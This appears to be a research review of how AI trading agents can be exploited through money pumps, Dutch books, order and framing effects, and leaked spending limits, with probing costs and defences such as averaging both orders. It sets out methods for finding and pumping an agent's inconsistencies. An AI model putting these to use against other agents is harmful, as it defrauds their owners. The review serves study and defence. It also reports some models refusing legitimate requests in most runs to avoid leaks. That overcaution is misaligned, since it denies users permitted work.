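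Some payments go round in loops, but these aren't money pumps. On the blockchain Polygon, Bitquery found 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent cycling between a few hundred paying addresses and a few dozen receiving ones. This loop and the constantly active wallet on Base account for 83% of the payments that Bitquery attributes to agents. Ling and colleagues traced a loop on Base in which a hub received $415,765 from a group of wallets and sent $408,848 back to the party that had funded those wallets. Unlike the victim of a money pump, who gets back only its goods, the funder of such a loop gets back nearly all its money.

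Goods can return to a seller through refunds, but these are rare too. Bitquery examined a checkout service on Base that holds the buyer's money until the merchant collects it. In August 2026 it recorded 70 refunds against about 168,000 completed payments, or about 4 in every 10,000. Most of these payments went through one processor, at an average of about $32, so they look more like shopping than paying for queries. Resales to other buyers wouldn't appear in this count.

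### How a public price protects the agent

Fungible goods make a money pump easier to run. They also make it easier to avoid, because many sellers can offer the same good and their competition tends to produce a public price. Suppose each of the three computing blocks sells openly for $40. An agent that has A but prefers B can sell A and buy B at that price, paying 0.2 cents in fees for the two payments at the x402 rate. It has no reason to pay an exploiter 50 cents for the swap.

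The protection also works when the prices differ. Suppose A costs $40, B costs $41 and C costs $43. A fair swap from A to B costs $1, and one from B to C costs $2. In the last swap, from C to A, the agent should receive $3. For any prices *p*, the differences cancel over a full lap:

(*p*_B − *p*_A) + (*p*_C − *p*_B) + (*p*_A − *p*_C) = 0

If prices don't change, an agent that never pays more than the difference between two goods' public prices plus trading costs can lose only the trading costs. At 0.2 cents a swap, a cycle of three swaps costs it 0.6 cents instead of $1.50. The agent still has cyclic preferences and may repeat the cycle many times, but an exploiter can collect little from it.

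Trading costs are higher in markets with few traders, because dealers there tend to buy for noticeably less than they sell for. If dealers buy each $40 block for $39.80 and sell it for $40.20, every swap costs the agent 40 cents. A lap of three swaps then costs $1.20 plus fees, nearly as much as the exploiter took. The agent also has to look up the price and find a source it can trust.

Money pumps are therefore most likely with goods that are standard enough to trade back but hard to compare on price, such as subscriptions, bookings and computing reservations with slightly different terms.

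### Would agents barter?

Agents that traded goods directly, without money, would probably get more offers to swap. Economists explain the use of money partly by the difficulty of barter. Barter requires a coincidence of wants, so an apple farmer who wants chickens has to find a chicken farmer who wants apples. With money, the farmer can sell apples to one person and buy chickens from another. Software can search for trading partners much faster than a farmer can, so agents might be able to manage without money.

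Imas and Krishnan tested this idea with agents built on language models. Each agent started with one good, wanted a different one, and could take one action per round. Pairs of agents bartered successfully, but with 8 to 12 agents the success rate fell below 50%. Part of the difficulty is that the number of possible pairs rises from 28 among 8 agents to 66 among 12. The holder of the good an agent wants is also less likely to want that agent's good in return. With 12 agents, the chance is only 1 in 11 if each agent is equally likely to want any of the other 11 goods.

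A central planner improved the results only slightly. Letting agents issue IOUs also did little, and the IOUs never became a currency, although the models described a currency as sensible in conversation. Adding an exchange with money let every agent meet its goal, but the experimenters caution that their exchange had none of the frictions of a real one.

The experiment didn't test exploitation, since each agent wanted a single good and had no preference cycle to exploit. But it suggests why barter would be risky for an agent with such a cycle. A bartering agent may have to accept several other goods to reach the one it wants, so a long chain of swaps would look normal. It would also lose the protection of a public price. A hundred goods have a hundred money prices but 4,950 barter exchange rates, one for each pair, and those rates may be inconsistent. Barter would also hinder the exploiter,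 which would have to take its premiums in goods and then find someone who wanted them.

Agents' owners have little reason to stop using money. It gave far better results in the experiment, and agents already use it for most of their payments. A single stablecoin, USDC, made up 99.6% of the x402 value that Hodge counted. Better models might solve the search problem, but owners would still need a common measure to check an agent's work. If an agent starts the day with 12 goods and ends it with 11 different ones, its owner can't tell whether it has lost value without pricing both sets.

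## How cheaply can a counterparty find an agent's inconsistencies?

An exploiter that holds the right goods still has to learn which swaps an agent will pay for. It can ask the agent to choose between goods or study the agent's past purchases. Doing either with a person would usually take too long to justify a gain of a few dollars. But a program can ask an AI model thousands of questions for less than $20, and what it finds may apply to every agent that runs the same model.

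### Asking about every pair

A catalogue of 20 goods contains 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. The exploiter asks the agent to choose from each pair ten times, because a language model's answers can vary. At 1 cent a question, the 1,900 questions cost $19, which is the probing cost in the break-even model.

The exploiter then looks through the answers for three goods that form a cycle. If the agent has a strict preference in every pair, some three goods in any longer cycle also form a cycle, so the exploiter doesn't have to look for longer ones. Suppose the agent prefers B to A, C to B, D to C and A to D. If the agent also prefers A to C, then A, B and C form a cycle. If it prefers C to A, then A, C and D do. Repeating this reasoning reduces any longer cycle to one of three goods.

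One cent per question may be an overestimate. A question about two goods might need only 200 tokens, and at an assumed $2 per million tokens the whole search would cost 76 cents.

The answers show which good the agent prefers but not how much it will pay to swap. If that premium is between 0 and 64 cents, the exploiter can offer the swap at 32 cents, then at 16 or 48 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. Six offers narrow the premium to within a cent. For three swaps, with each offer repeated ten times, that adds 180 questions, or $1.80.

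### Inferring a cycle from purchases

Economists can find inconsistencies in a buyer's purchases without asking the buyer anything. If a buyer chooses bundle A when bundle B costs no more, the buyer reveals a preference for A over B, and the preference is strict if B costs less. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out cycles that contain a strict preference, so if a chain of revealed preferences runs from A to B, the buyer must not also reveal a strict preference for B over A.

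Suppose an agent rents hours on two kinds of chip. On Monday, the first chip costs $1 an hour and the second costs $2, and the agent rents five hours on the second for $10, although five hours on the first would have cost $5. On Tuesday, the prices are swapped, and the agent rents five hours on the first for $10, although five hours on the second would have cost $5. On each day, it reveals a strict preference for the bundle it rejected on the other day, which violates the axiom.

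Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, turn such a violation into a sum of money. An exploiter that can book hours in advance buys each bundle on the day it costs $5 and sells it to the agent on the day it costs $10. It makes $5 on each, or $10 in all. The money pump index divides this by what the agent spent, so here it is 10/20 = 0.5. For a cycle of *n* purchases, with prices *p* and bundles *x*,

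Index = Σ *p*_k · (*x*_k − *x*_(k+1)) / Σ *p*_k · *x*_k

where the bundle after the last one is the first.

In this version, the agent pays $20 whether or not there is an exploiter, so the index measures how much the agent wastes. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) describes a version closer to the three-good pump. On Monday, the agent passed up a bundle that was $5 cheaper, so it should be willing to pay at least $5 to swap that bundle for the one it chose. On Tuesday, it should be willing to pay at least $5 to swap back. After paying $5 for each swap, it has the same hours as before and $10 less. This works only if prices change between the swaps and the agent makes the same choices again.

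Violations are common in human shopping, but the sums are small. Echenique and colleagues found that 396 of 494 American households violated the axiom at least once in two years of grocery purchases. The index was typically about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 a month. This may overstate the inconsistency, because the records showed shelf prices, which can differ from what shoppers paid, and the researchers couldn't rule out that such errors explained the violations.

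The number of possible cycles grows very quickly with the number of purchases. For 26 purchases there are about 4.4 × 10²⁵ cycles, too many to list in order to average the index over all of them. Kader instead samples sets of cycles at random, which produces estimates in seconds. An exploiter has an easier task because it needs only one profitable cycle, not an average.

It can even find the largest total profit directly. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, imagine a trader that supplies every bundle the buyer wants but buys those bundles in a different order. If σ is a reordering of the purchase dates, the most the trader can make is

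Total = max over σ of Σ *p*_t · (*x*_t − *x*_σ(t))

The trader must match bundles to the days on which to buy them. This resembles matching bakeries to cafés at the lowest delivery cost, a standard problem in optimal transport. Lanier and colleagues prove that the trader's total gain equals the least the buyer can have overspent under any utility function that adds up across purchases. A linear program, a routine type of optimization, computes this figure.

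They also show that the trader doesn't need to predict individual purchases. If it knows how often each set of prices and each bundle occurs, it can make as much per period in the long run as it could with perfect foresight. Aggregate statistics could therefore be enough, as long as the patterns stay stable and the trader can store the goods.

However, this total includes profits from buyers whose preferences contain no cycle. Suppose an agent buys one hour of computing at $1 and, a week later, two hours at $2 each. These purchases satisfy GARP, but buying two hours in the first week and one in the second would have cost $4 instead of $5. The agent may have had more work in the second week. A trader that stores cheap hours for busy weeks is providing an ordinary service.

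Purchase records are also hard to get. The public x402 data shows payments but not the goods bought, and a typical seller sees only its own sales. A large platform that records prices, alternatives and choices can use this method much more easily.

### Why software is easier to probe than people

Copies of an AI model may share the same inconsistencies, so a counterparty that finds them in one copy can exploit many others. Shared mistakes can also affect prices, according to Hadfield and Koh's *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025). Prices can still reflect what people want if each AI buyer is small and the buyers' mistakes are independent and average out to zero, but mistakes that all lean the same way can distort prices.

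Many AI sessions also start with no memory of earlier ones, so repeating a question across ten sessions won't make the agent suspicious the way it would a person. An exploiter can change one detail at a time, such as the price or the wording, and compare the answers. Agents that keep records of past offers don't have this weakness.

An exploiter may not need to approach the agent if it runs on an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its internal numerical settings. Anyone can download such a model and test it privately, without the agent's owner or anyone else in the market seeing the search.

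With such a model, the exploiter can read preferences more directly than from answers. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, call them "easier to inspect than those of a human". Before a model picks its next token, it computes a score for every possible token. If the model must answer with just "A" or "B", the chance that it picks B over A is

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*u*_B − *u*_A)/τ))

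Here *u* is the score, and τ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. With a score gap of 1.4, the model picks B about 80% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 94% of the time at 0.5. The gap doesn't change with the temperature, so reading it once replaces asking the same question ten times. At 1 cent a reading, testing 190 pairs costs $1.90, or $3.80 if the exploiter lists the goods in both orders to check for position bias.

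For closed models, Buchanan and Foster have to estimate the scores from repeated answers, as an exploiter would. Their method also relies on one-token answers. If an agent reasons for several paragraphs before choosing, no single score determines its choice, so an exploiter would have to ask it repeatedly.

### Do negotiating agents give away their limits?

An agent can also reveal its reservation price, the most it will pay or the least it will accept. A seller that learns a buyer would pay $80 for a $60 keyboard can charge $80. Even a perfectly coherent agent can get a bad bargain this way.

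An exploiter can't find a cycle from an agent's reservation prices for separate goods, because numbers always form a ranking. If the agent would pay up to $40 for A, $41 for B and $43 for C, then C ranks first and A last. To find a cycle, the exploiter needs to know what the agent will pay for each swap. Once it has found one, if the agent's limit on a swap leaks, the exploiter can charge 50 cents instead of guessing 10.

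Agents differ greatly in how well they keep limits secret. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models on tasks such as refunds and second-hand sales. The share of negotiations in which a model stated its user's limit ranged from 2% to 80%. In one case, an agent asked a broadband company for a $165 credit but added that its client would complain if she didn't get at least $145. The company's side settled at $145.

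Liu programmed the counterparty to offer exactly the agent's limit once the agent revealed it. Adding one sentence that revealed the limit cut a rule-based agent's share of the available gain from 0.70 to zero. For two language models, the sentence cut the share by about 0.3 in negotiations that reached a deal both with and without it. Many real counterparties may be less ruthless in exploiting a leak.

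Larger commercial models leak less often, but some avoid leaks by refusing too much. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested 13 models in conversations with a counterparty that probed for private information. Nine mostly protected their users while following instructions, revealing a private limit in 2% of runs on the main test and 9% on newer test items. Three others almost never leaked, but they refused legitimate requests in 67% and 82% of runs, respectively. Special instructions and extra training reduced leaks only by increasing these refusals, or the reverse.

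An agent's offers can reveal its spending limit even if it never states it. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) gives the example of an agent that bids $2,600, $2,850 and $2,950 for health insurance. The shrinking steps suggest a budget near $3,000. In 3,000 simulated negotiations, prediction software inferred the budget from the negotiation record with 82% to 83% accuracy, counting a guess as correct if it was off by no more than 5% of the range of possible budgets. Randomly changing the offers cut accuracy to between 33% and 40%, but it also cut the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 97% to 90%. The simulated agents followed a simple formula that raised every bid towards the budget, so language models' budgets may be harder to infer.

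A counterparty that knows the other side's limit doesn't necessarily profit from it. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) had AI buyers and sellers bargain over groceries. When only one side knew the other's reservation price, the informed side got on average just 28% to 42% of the available gain, depending on the model. It tended to give way to the other side's ambitious opening offers. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents modelled the other side's preferences accurately but didn't reliably get better deals.

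This is weak protection. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that training agents to earn more made them stronger bargainers, and a simple script such as Liu's counterparty can use a limit without bargaining skill. A neutral intermediary may offer better protection. In one bargaining set-up in *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a verifier confirms that there is a price at which both sides would profit, without revealing either side's exact limit.

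### What makes probing more expensive

If an agent has no preference among 20 goods and picks at random, some of the 1,140 possible groups of three goods will appear to have a cycle by chance. The exploiter can demand more agreement among the agent's ten answers per pair, but it will then miss real cycles in agents whose answers vary. The table compares an agent that picks at random with one that has a real cycle and chooses its preferred good 80% of the time.

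| Answers out of 10 that must agree | False cycles expected among 20 random goods | Chance of detecting the real cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 122 | 90% |
| 8 | 0.4 | 31% |
| 9 | 0.003 | 5% |

An exploiter can solve this problem by asking more questions. Asking another 100 questions about each pair in a suspected cycle costs $3, so the exploiter can start with a loose rule for flagging cycles and retest the best candidates. If the agent's choices are very random, the exploiter may pay for many retests and find nothing.

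Private instructions can make copies of a model behave differently. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Wen (2025) found that a model's choices satisfied GARP substantially less well when it was told to act as a specialist, such as an economist or a biotechnology expert. Instructions can therefore create inconsistencies as well as hide them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that the results of such tests depend on the prompt, the model, its version and what the choices are about.

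These differences raise the cost only modestly. Suppose only one agent in five keeps the cycle that the exploiter found in the public model. The exploiter can retest the three pairs on each agent with 30 questions, which cost 30 cents. Testing ten agents to find two victims adds $3 to the $19 search. At 1 cent a trade, two victims yield $29.40, so the exploiter still makes $7.40.

After a model update, the exploiter can ask another 30 questions to check whether the cycle is still there. Frequent updates protect agents most when few of them run the same version, because the exploiter then has few victims from which to recover the cost of each new search.

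Markets can also limit how many offers a counterparty makes. At 20 offers a day, 1,900 questions would take 95 days, but an exploiter with 19 false identities could finish in five. The limit therefore works only if the market verifies who is behind each account. A reputation system has the same weakness, since an exploiter can abandon an account with bad reviews and open another.

Charging a fee for each offer makes the search more expensive even if the exploiter uses false identities. At 5 cents an offer, the 1,900 questions add $95, bringing the cost of the search to $114. A victim that stays for ten laps yields $13.20 after fees, so the exploiter needs nine identical victims to break even instead of two. Honest sellers would also pay the fee.

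Neither fees nor offer limits affect a search on a downloaded model. An exploiter that finds a cycle this way needs to make only three offers in the market, which cost 15 cents in fees and are well within a limit of 20 a day. If the agent refuses the first swap, the exploiter can move on to the next agent.

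## Do language models have inconsistencies to exploit?

An exploiter can profit from searching for a preference cycle only if the agent has one. In experiments, language models rarely form such cycles when they choose between simple investments, once researchers average their choices across different orders of the options. But many models change their choice when the order or wording changes, and their probability forecasts often contradict one another. An exploiter that chooses how to present its offers may therefore be able to pump an agent whose averaged preferences are coherent.

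### Noise, framing effects and true cycles

An agent that picks B over A in the morning and A over B in the afternoon may not have cyclic preferences. It may be noisy, giving different answers to the same question, or it may show a framing effect, where something irrelevant, such as which option comes first, changes its answer. A true preference cycle remains after averaging over repeated questions to remove noise and over varied presentations to remove framing effects.

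| Fault | How to detect it | What an exploiter needs | A simple defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Ask the same question again | Offers cheap enough to repeat | Treat a refusal as final |
| Framing effect | Change the order or the wording | Control over the presentation | Ask in both orders and average |
| True cycle | Compare three goods in pairs, after averaging | The right three goods | Keep a fixed ranking |

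Noise in an agent's choices can lose it money when offers are cheap to make. Suppose an agent values A, B and C equally but, one time in ten, accepts an offer to pay 50 cents to swap one for another. An exploiter that repeats each offer until the agent accepts needs about ten offers per swap, or 30 to take the agent from A to B to C and back to A. At 1 cent an offer, the exploiter spends about 30 cents to collect $1.50. A platform fee of 5 cents an offer would wipe out the profit.

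A true cycle is the easiest fault to exploit once someone has found it, because the exploiter doesn't have to repeat offers or control how they are presented.

### Choosing between investments

Buchanan and Foster used one-token answers to look for cycles in choices between investment portfolios. They described each portfolio by its expected return and standard deviation, which measures how widely the returns vary. In one question, option A offered a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10%, and option B offered 12% with a standard deviation of 20%.

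They tested seven open-weight and five commercial models, none of which reasoned before answering in the main experiment.

The transitivity test uses chains in which a model preferred one portfolio to a second and the second to a third. The transitivity score is the share of these chains that didn't form a cycle, in which the model also prefers the third portfolio to the first. The table also gives scores for treating identical options equally and for ignoring a clearly worse third option. A perfect score is 1.

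| Model | Transitivity | Identical options | Worse option added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.986 | 0.797 | 0.327 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.088 | 0.824 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
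| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 |

Buchanan and Foster give 0.957 as the lowest transitivity score in their discussion, but their table lists 0.857 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which means that about one chain in seven closed into a cycle. Some of those cycles may be noise, because the score comes from samples of 25 answers. If a model favours one portfolio 52% of the time, the other will still win about 42% of samples that size. The cycles in the open-weight models can't be sampling noise, since those models' scores don't depend on sampled answers.

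Changing the wording or format also changed how often cycles appeared. When Buchanan and Foster put the same portfolios in a compact table, Ministral's transitivity score fell from 0.994 to 0.893. Gemma 2's fell from 0.986 to 0.890 when they replaced a few words with neutral synonyms. An exploiter could therefore look for a wording or format that produces more cycles.

The models were consistent in other ways. Every model favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both. All were averse to risk, though the strength of the aversion varied almost fourfold. Risk aversion does not in itself make an agent vulnerable to a money pump, because an agent that always gives up some return for less risk can still have coherent preferences.

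High transitivity scores don't rule out a pump, since an exploiter needs only one cycle. If 1% of the 1,140 possible groups of three goods in a catalogue of 20 formed cycles, the exploiter would have about 11 to choose from. But cycles are most likely among goods the model values almost equally, where a small disturbance can reverse a choice. The agent might pay only a cent or two for such a swap, so the exploiter would need many such swaps to recover the cost of the search.

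### How much the order matters

The scores for identical portfolios show a strong position bias. An unbiased model would have picked each label half the time, but Gemma 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.000, which means they picked the same label practically every time.

Buchanan and Foster argue that this position bias has no economic consequence because it appears only when the portfolios are identical, but their appendix shows that it also affects choices between different portfolios. They showed seven open-weight models pairs of different portfolios in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position both times. Position alone decided 14% of the choices that traded a higher return against more risk, and 42% of the choices between portfolios of roughly equal value. It decided none of the 1,260 comparisons in which one portfolio had both a higher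 return and less risk.

Their fitted equations make it possible to estimate what the first position is worth. The gap between the scores for the first and second options is

Score gap = α + κ × (*V*_first − *V*_second)

Here *V* is the value of a portfolio, α is the bonus for appearing first, and κ converts value into score. The bonus is therefore equivalent to α/κ of the model's units of value, and each unit is roughly one percentage point of expected return. For Llama 3.1 (70B), α/κ is 0.590/0.162, or about 3.6 points. For Qwen 3 (14B), it is about 2.2 points. Gemma 4 has a slight bias towards the second position.

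These are averages, and the bias varies from one pair to another. Qwen 3 (8B) favoured the first position on one set of portfolios and the second position on another. An exploiter would have to test which order works for the goods it is selling, which would take a few more questions.

Adding a third option can also change how strongly a model prefers one portfolio to another. Buchanan and Foster added a portfolio that was worse than both of the others, which shouldn't have affected the odds of choosing one over the other. If the odds change by a factor *f*, the score is 2/(1 + *f*). Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to a fifteenfold change, and Llama 3.1 (8B)'s score of 0.920 to a change of about 17%. A seller who could predict the effect of such a decoy could use it to make their good look better. The score doesn't show whether sellers could predict this, because it doesn't record which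 way the odds moved.

### A pump that works by choosing the order

The transitivity scores don't reveal whether an exploiter could profit from position bias, because Buchanan and Foster removed the bias before calculating them. They presented each pair in both orders and combined the two score gaps:

Corrected gap = ½ × (gap in the original order − gap in the reversed order)

The bonus for coming first is the same in both gaps, so it cancels, which makes this a sensible way to measure a model's preferences between the portfolios themselves. But an exploiter has no reason to show both orders, and the experiment didn't test an exploiter who picks the more profitable order.

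In an invented example, an agent starts with good A. It values A at $3.00, B at $2.90 and C at $2.80, and adds 50 cents to whichever good an offer lists first. The exploiter always lists its own good first.

| Swap | Change in value | Bonus for coming first | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for B | −$0.10 | $0.50 | $0.40 |
| B for C | −$0.10 | $0.50 | $0.40 |
| C for A | +$0.20 | $0.50 | $0.70 |
| Full lap | $0.00 | $1.50 | $1.50 |

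The agent ends with A and has lost $1.50, as much as the agent with the true cycle lost in the original three-good pump. Its underlying values contain no cycle, and a test that averaged both orders would give it a perfect transitivity score. For any values *v* and a bonus *b*, the premiums over a lap of *n* swaps add up to

Σ (*v*_new − *v*_old + *b*) = *n* × *b*

because the changes in value cancel when the agent gets back the good it began with. The exploiter doesn't even need a third good. Swapping A for B and back again earns 40 cents and then 60 cents, or $1.00 for two swaps.

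This pump works only between goods of similar value. If B were worth $2.40, the 50-cent bonus wouldn't make up for the 60-cent drop, and the agent would refuse to pay for the first swap. That fits the finding that position decided many close choices but none of the obvious ones.

The agent's owner can stop the pump by asking the model about each offer twice, with the order of the goods reversed the second time, and averaging the answers. The 50-cent bonus then cancels out, and the agent won't pay anything to swap A for B. The second question costs a cent or less. Software that always lists the agent's current good first would also stop the pump if the model favours the first position, but would make it worse if the model favours the second.

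The experiment also doesn't show whether models would pay for what they choose. A model that picks the first of two portfolios in a questionnaire might not pay to exchange the second for it, especially if it can see what it paid for the last exchange. Stronger evidence would have to come from agents that trade in marketplaces.

### Rankings that change with the order

Moral judgements show a similar dependence on order. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two wrongs was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles, including loyalty, fairness and care for people's physical well-being. They wrote up each of the 21 possible pairs of principles at six levels of severity and presented each version in both orders, which produced 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all.

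Only 36 of the 60 sets fitted a single ranking, even though a model had to follow the ranking just half the time in each pair. At a threshold of 90%, 8 sets passed. GPT-5.2 did best, passing the easier test in 10 of its 12 sets and the stricter one in 6.

These figures look much worse than the portfolio scores because a set fails if even one of its 35 groups of three forms a cycle. If 1.5% of the groups formed cycles independently, about 41% of the sets would fail, close to the 40% that did. This comparison is rough because cycles in the same set aren't independent. If the answers were coin flips, only about one set in 416 would produce a single ranking and pass.

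Reversing the order within each pair changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, xAI's Grok model ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs in the original order, but as the second least serious in the reversed order.

Wasson and colleagues also show that averaging can create an orderly ranking where there was none. When they averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a single ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least serious. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this average ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. Llama 4 still had cycles in 11 of the 35 groups, compared with about nine expected from coin flips.

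This is a reason for caution about the portfolio scores, which also rest on averages. The problem should be smaller there, because Buchanan and Foster averaged only two presentations of the same pair, whereas Wasson and colleagues also averaged over different stories. Moral judgements aren't goods an exploiter can sell, so the result matters for trade mainly because it shows the same sensitivity to order in newer models and on a very different subject.

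### Forecasts that guarantee a loss

A Dutch book exploits contradictory probabilities instead of cyclic preferences. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) looked for such contradictions in 365,100 answers from 15 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.

In the basic test, they gave a model a stock's returns over the past 60 trading days and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which combine into 14 events, such as "the return falls in one of the two middle ranges". They asked for the probability of each event in a separate session, then calculated the most that a bettor could be sure of winning by betting at those probabilities.

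In their worked example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the return would fall in the range just below zero and 0.3833 that it would fall in the range just above zero. It gave the two ranges combined a probability of 0.8167, more than the 0.7833 that the two add up to. If a contract on each of these three events pays $1 when the event happens, a bettor can buy the first two from the model for 78.33 cents and sell it the third for 81.67 cents. If the return falls in either range, the bettor receives $1 and pays out $1. Otherwise, no contract pays. Either way, the bettor keeps the difference of 3.34 cents, about 1.1% of the $3 at stake.

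The general calculation chooses the bets that earn the most in the worst case:

Guaranteed profit = max over bets *b* of min over outcomes *j* of Σ *b*_i × (*M*_ij − *p*_i)

Here *p*_i is the model's probability for event *i*, and *M*_ij is 1 if the event happens in outcome *j* and 0 if it doesn't. A negative *b* is a bet against an event. The bet sizes add up to at most 1, so the result is a share of the total stake. It also equals the smallest adjustment that would make the forecasts coherent. In the worked example, moving each probability by about 1.1 percentage points removes the contradiction.

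The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% of the stake for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 19.9% for Mistral Small 3.2. That is about $2 and $199 on contracts with a total face value of $1,000.

The models only stated forecasts and did not buy or sell contracts. Andrews and Sarkar describe the profits as a measure of incoherence rather than a financial return. A real agent would probably ask for a margin. If it required 1 cent in its favour on each $1 contract, the bettor's guaranteed profit would fall by 1% of the stake. That would eliminate the profit from GPT-OSS-120B on about 94 of the 100 stock-date combinations in the sample, but Mistral Small would still lose almost 19%.

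In GPT-OSS-120B, 95% of answers were identical across five attempts, so little of the incoherence was noise. Rounding could account for at most 0.005% of the stake. Framing mattered much more. Andrews and Sarkar found that adding an irrelevant remark to the question usually increased the guaranteed profit, in some cases about tenfold. The remarks mentioned such things as the requester's optimism, a phone battery at 70%, and a gut feeling from someone who admitted to knowing little about forecasting. The experiment placed them in notes from the person requesting the forecast, but a counterparty could easily put similar remarks in its messages.

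### One conversation or many

When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one question, its incoherence almost disappeared. Filbry, Melo and Gal found a similar pattern with forecasts about politics, technology and entertainment (*From Prompts to Posteriors*, 2026). They checked the forecasts against three rules of probability: the chances of all possible outcomes must add up to 1, a broader event can't be less likely than a narrower one it includes, and rewording an event mustn't change its probability.

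When Filbry and colleagues asked each question in a separate chat, the models broke the rules in more than half the scenarios in almost every test. Within a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 (31B) in one. The researchers conclude that models can apply the rules when they see their earlier answers, but have no stable set of beliefs across chats.

That difference matters for trading because many agents start each session afresh. An exploiter could open a new session for each bet so that the agent never sees two contradictory prices together. The agent's owner can reduce this risk by adding a record of its forecasts and open bets to every new session. The test doesn't show that this would be enough in a busy market, where the record might hold thousands of related bets.

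Contradictions can also arise over time, when an agent's forecast today disagrees with what it expects to forecast tomorrow. Suppose an agent gives a 50% chance that a price will rise, but its forecast for tomorrow, averaged over the news it might hear overnight, would be 60%. A bettor can pay the agent 50 cents today for a contract that pays $1 if the price rises, then sell it back tomorrow for 60 cents on average. By also betting on the news at the agent's own odds, the bettor can make that profit certain.

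Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, calculate how much a bettor can take this way if the agent can't owe more than it has. Let *D* be the largest difference between the probabilities that today's forecast and the average future forecast give to any event. Then

Largest sure loss = *D*/(1 + *D*)

as a share of the agent's starting wealth. In the example, *D* is 0.10, so an agent with $100 can be sure to lose at most $9.09. Even if the two forecasts disagreed completely, with *D* equal to 1, the limit would be half its wealth.

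This limit covers one update. If a bettor exploited the same 10-point gap in five updates in a row, the agent would lose about 38% of its money. The formula doesn't apply to a money pump with goods, where an agent can keep paying premiums until it runs out of money or stops trading.

### Do reasoning and scale help?

Models that reason before answering tend to be more coherent. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models on completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, the four axioms behind expected utility. Choices made with reasoning turned on satisfied these axioms more consistently. When asked to choose between a gamble and a certain payment, a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, almost always picked the one with the higher expected value.

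Reasoning didn't protect Qwen3-4B from emotional framing. Tak and colleagues had it choose between a gamble and a certain payment. When they told it to feel afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the odds, but anger made it gamble more often, even when the certain payment was worth more. A counterparty that could produce both moods could sell the agent a lottery ticket for more than its expected value while it was angry, then buy the ticket back for less while it was afraid. That would be harder in practice than in the experiment, where the researchers controlled the model's instructions.

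Reasoning may not remove position bias either. Buchanan and Foster asked four models to explain their reasoning before choosing a portfolio. The position bias grew in all four, and Qwen 3 (8B) also switched from favoring the first position to favoring the second. Part of the increase came from the models choosing more decisively in general. After dividing by κ to allow for that, the bias was still 1.6 to 3.2 times as large as before. These models had only 8 or 9 billion parameters, and models trained to reason may behave differently.

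*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) found that coherence also rises with model size. When asked to choose between pairs of outcomes, larger models made choices that fitted a single utility scale more closely and contained fewer cycles. If this trend continues, the most capable agents will have the fewest true cycles to exploit.

Other results only partly support the trend. In the portfolio tests, the larger Llama and Qwen models had higher transitivity scores than the smaller ones, but Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, scored lower than the older Gemma 2, with 9 billion. In the forecasting tests, more coherent models were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But the most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, which scored higher on coherence than the newer flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic that Andrews and Sarkar also tested.

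The evidence is weakest for the models that companies would probably choose for important purchases. Andrews and Sarkar tested some recent flagship models, but only on forecasts. The portfolio and moral tests measured preference cycles, but mostly in older or smaller models, and almost entirely without reasoning. None of these studies includes GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released or announced in September 2026. Results from GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 4.5 may exaggerate the cycles in these newer models, and they provide little evidence of how much order and wording affect the newer models.

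### Must a next-word predictor be exploitable?

Goldstein (2024), in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that no improvement of this kind can fully solve the problem. A language model calculates which words are likely to come next, so when asked to choose an action, it produces the description most likely to follow the question. Goldstein argues that this differs from picking the most valuable action, because the likelihood of a description and the value of an action have different mathematical structures. Goldstein concludes that the model's preferences must contain cycles and its probabilities must be incoherent, so an exploiter can always use a money pump or a Dutch book against it.

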